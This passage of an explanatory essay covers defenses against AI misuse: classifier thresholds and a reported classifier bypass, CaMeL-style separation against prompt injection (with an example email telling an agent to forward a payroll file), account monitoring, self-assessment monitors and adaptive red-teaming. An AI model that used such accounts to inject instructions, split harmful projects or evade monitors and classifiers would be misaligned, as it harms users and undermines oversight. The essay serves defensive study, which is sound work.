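Refusal rates also depend on how much a company decides to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past these classifiers. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic says the method gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Its new classifier blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but flags more harmless programming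 requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking virology and toxicology work that could be misused.

Checking the exchange is most useful against poems and reworded requests, because the harmful content has to appear in the answer. It is much less useful against a project split across several requests, because each answer may be harmless. It also can't easily correct a misread photograph, a losing Go move or a bad price. Those outputs contain nothing forbidden, so a checker would need the right answer to detect the mistake.

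### Limiting what an input can cause

Even if no filter detects a malicious email, a developer can prevent its text from determining what an agent does. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to do this in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models and let only one read text from strangers. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design and describes how the parts work together.

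Suppose an employee asks her assistant to find the caterer's latest email and send the price of Friday's lunch to Priya in accounts. The work proceeds in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the price and sends it to Priya.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the price. This model can't use any tools.
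4. The software checks its security rules and sends the message.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll file. The planning model never reads the email. The instruction may change the value that the quarantined model returns, but that model can do nothing else, and no step in the program opens the payroll file. At worst, Priya receives a wrong value instead of the price.

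Some tasks need more protection, because the untrusted text has to supply part of the action. If the employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's email, an attacker who can alter the email can change the recipient. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Write $R(v)$ for the permitted readers of a value $v$. A simple rule lets a message containing $v_1,\ldots,v_k$ go to a recipient $r$ only if

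$$r \in R(v_1) \cap \cdots \cap R(v_k).$$

If the contract's permitted readers are the employee's colleagues and the real supplier, the software won't send it to the attacker.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, while completing tasks about as well as an ordinary agent. Rewording the email doesn't get around the separation, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The software must still be correct and the rules sensible, and a designer could easily leave a gap. In EchoLeak, data left the company when a browser loaded an image, so the rules would have to treat loading an outside image as sending a message.

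False data can still get through. If the attacker changes the caterer's price from £600 to £900, the assistant follows its plan exactly and sends Priya the wrong figure. Pramod and colleagues distinguish attacks that change an agent's task from those that give it wrong answers while it continues with the right task. CaMeL's labels record that the price came from the caterer's email, but the employee told the assistant to look there, and permission to read the price doesn't make it correct.

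The false report of a stagnating market would get through the same way. Limits on an agent's actions, like the price limits in Lee and Park's simulation, can contain the damage but can't correct the data.

The main drawback is reduced flexibility. CaMeL's planning model has to choose the steps before the email is read, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" without giving up some protection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the general rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and it recommends agents with narrower jobs.

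Larger systems need the same separation at every point where untrusted text enters. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to teams of agents. In one example, injected text reaches both a database agent and the coordinating agent, but it can't change either one's plan because both receive it as tool output. According to the paper, the loss of usefulness should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

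Pramod and colleagues also used the idea to build a monitor in which one part reads the untrusted text and another gives the verdict. This separation could make the monitor harder to manipulate, but they left the design out of their main comparison.

These designs protect a user from other people's text. They do little when the user is the attacker, as in attacks that use poems or split projects, because the planning model treats the user's request as trustworthy.

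### Following an account over time

An attacker who splits a project into separate requests needs several answers, and one who keeps rewording a request needs many attempts. A provider that keeps records can notice either pattern. A sequential monitor covers only one conversation, so the provider also has to link activity across conversations and accounts.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a rule that took effect in June 2026, under which the company keeps requests to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days. The rule covers many business customers whose data Anthropic had not previously stored. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators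 then examine the activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts involved.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all kinds of violations. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Neither figure is the true error rate, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, while others may open a new account instead.

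Keeping records is a problem for banks, hospitals and law firms, which often must protect the information they put into a model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes that customers store the records themselves, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search the records for patterns of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, without review by Anthropic's staff.

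OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system. OpenAI receives a warning's category and severity, but its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. Neither announcement gives a detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the companies get from the stored data.

Both designs let fewer people read private material, but automated systems still analyse it. The designs may also make investigation harder. If two customers each hold half of the evidence for a split project, neither can recognise the project from its own records, and the provider would have to connect the two halves from limited signals.

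Some requests remain ambiguous even with a full history. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in some code, which could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. OpenAI therefore gives verified security workers access to capabilities that it restricts for others. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for work such as testing a company's defenses by breaking into them, because the legitimacy of this work depends on who does it and with whose permission. Anthropic chose to block such work on Fable 5 until the company had better ways to limit access to trustworthy users.

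OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers get a model that refuses security work less often, but OpenAI may restrict its use where the company can't observe what customers do with it.

Users must provide personal information to get this access. Biometric Update reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and other identity checks, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of their device. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to start using a physical security key or lose their access. A key makes it harder to take over an account with a stolen password, but it doesn't stop a verified person from misusing the account.

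Identity checks can show that one person controls several accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues proved that the messages alone can't show this. But the checks only help if they cover the attacker's accounts, and accounts that send only ordinary requests may not be covered, because those requests don't require trusted access. An attacker can also get around the checks by recruiting other people.

Account monitoring helps least with prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. A mail service can judge the sender instead, but this failed to stop the phishing campaign Barracuda described.

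### Abstaining or asking a person

A system can also abstain, as the bird-or-bicycle contest allowed. This works only if the system has some way to detect when it should abstain. Its own confidence is a poor guide in several of the cases. KataGo, for example, often estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it lost its ring of stones.

For agents, the possible damage is a better guide. Suppose an action has probability $q$ of being harmful and would then cost $L$, and a person who checks it would catch a share $d$ of harmful actions. If the interruption costs $c$, asking is worthwhile when

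$$q \times L \times d > c.$$

If one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, each fraud costs £50,000, and a reviewer catches half of them, asking the reviewer for approval saves an average of £2.50 per transfer. That justifies an interruption that costs 50 pence. At the same error rate, the interruption wouldn't be justified for a calendar entry that takes £20 worth of time to correct.

Alarm fatigue can lower the share $d$, and so can a misleading description, like the sales agent's account of its search in Reco's demonstration. An approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient and files, taken from the software that will carry out the action rather than from the agent's explanation.

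A person can also review conversations afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude to choose which ones to review. After each response, the model follows a short added instruction to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

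With Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement between two automated systems, so they don't show how much misuse both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A conversation that misleads the model may also mislead its self-assessment.

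Even at a 1% false alarm rate, reviewing the flags from a million harmless conversations would take one person 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, at two minutes per flag. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most urgent cases. Under Anthropic's plan for business customers, the customer has to provide the reviewers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Customers in regulated industries had asked to use their own staff, who have clearance to read the material.

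Human review after the model answers comes too late to withhold the answer, but it can stop the next step of a campaign and improve the other defenses. For borderline requests, a quick fallback can replace human review. When Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier gets a somewhat worse answer but doesn't have to wait for a reviewer.

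Referring a decision to a person works well when someone is nearby, such as a guard at a locked gate, or when the decision can wait, such as a payment that can be made in the afternoon. It works much less well for a Go program, which has to move before its time runs out. During training, an AI judge may mark far too many answers for people to check them all. People can still check a sample, which should be enough to notice that a model has started submitting the same two-word heading for most questions.

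### Testing against attackers who adapt

Developers can look for failures before attackers do, but their testers need to adapt their attacks to the defense. Nasr and colleagues found that success against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defense will withstand adaptive ones. Two defenses that held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1% failed more than 95% of the time once the attacks were adapted to them.

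The bounty programme for the first Constitutional Classifiers had several features of a good adaptive test. Participants received a description of the system, and most could resubmit after learning which of their answers had met the standard. Testing the complete system also exposed a programming error that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. The error had let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after a classifier flagged its answer.

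The programme paid out once an answer reached half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so participants had less reason to look for a more detailed one. The ten questions also varied greatly in difficulty, so a different selection could have given a different result. Four reports got at least half the detail on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

The time it takes to find a working method is often more informative than the success rate per attempt. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final version of the newer classifiers took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time for any of the four versions but still less than a week's work for one person. The only universal jailbreak against the version that used one classifier to read question and answer together took 100 hours.

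Good testing produces more failures than a developer can fix at once, so Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. A method that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have scored highly then but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects that flaw.

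### Known attacks and new ones

Once testers have found an attack, developers can often stop it by retraining. The table compares each repair's effect on the attack it targeted with its effect on other inputs.

| Case | Repair | Targeted attack | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Retraining on padded messages | Filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack | Spammers could look for new words |
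| Code scanners | Training on misleading comments | Success fell from 42% to 0.16% | Success of renamed variables rose from 43% to 90% |
| Go | Training on positions from the gift attack and a cyclic attack | Gift attack's wins fell from 91% to 0% | A new cyclic attack won 56% of games even against a long search |
| Reworded requests | Safety examples in eight grammatical forms | Success of hypotheticals fell from 85% to 8% | Success of plain commands rose from 0% to 23% |
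| Automated judges | Training on empty openings | Worst false-positive rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9% | No adaptive test reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | A new cybersecurity classifier | Blocked more than 99% of the time | Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks |

The repairs worked well on their targets, and some, like the one for the judges, required few resources. But the results in the last column range from untested to worse than before. In the two cases where attack success rates rose, researchers noticed only because they also tested inputs that the repair didn't target. A developer who repeated only the original attack would have found the repair almost completely successful.

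The compute counted for a repair also leaves out the search for the attack, which in the Go experiments took far more compute than the retraining. A defender can avoid that search by waiting for real attackers to do it, but somebody else then suffers the first successful attack.
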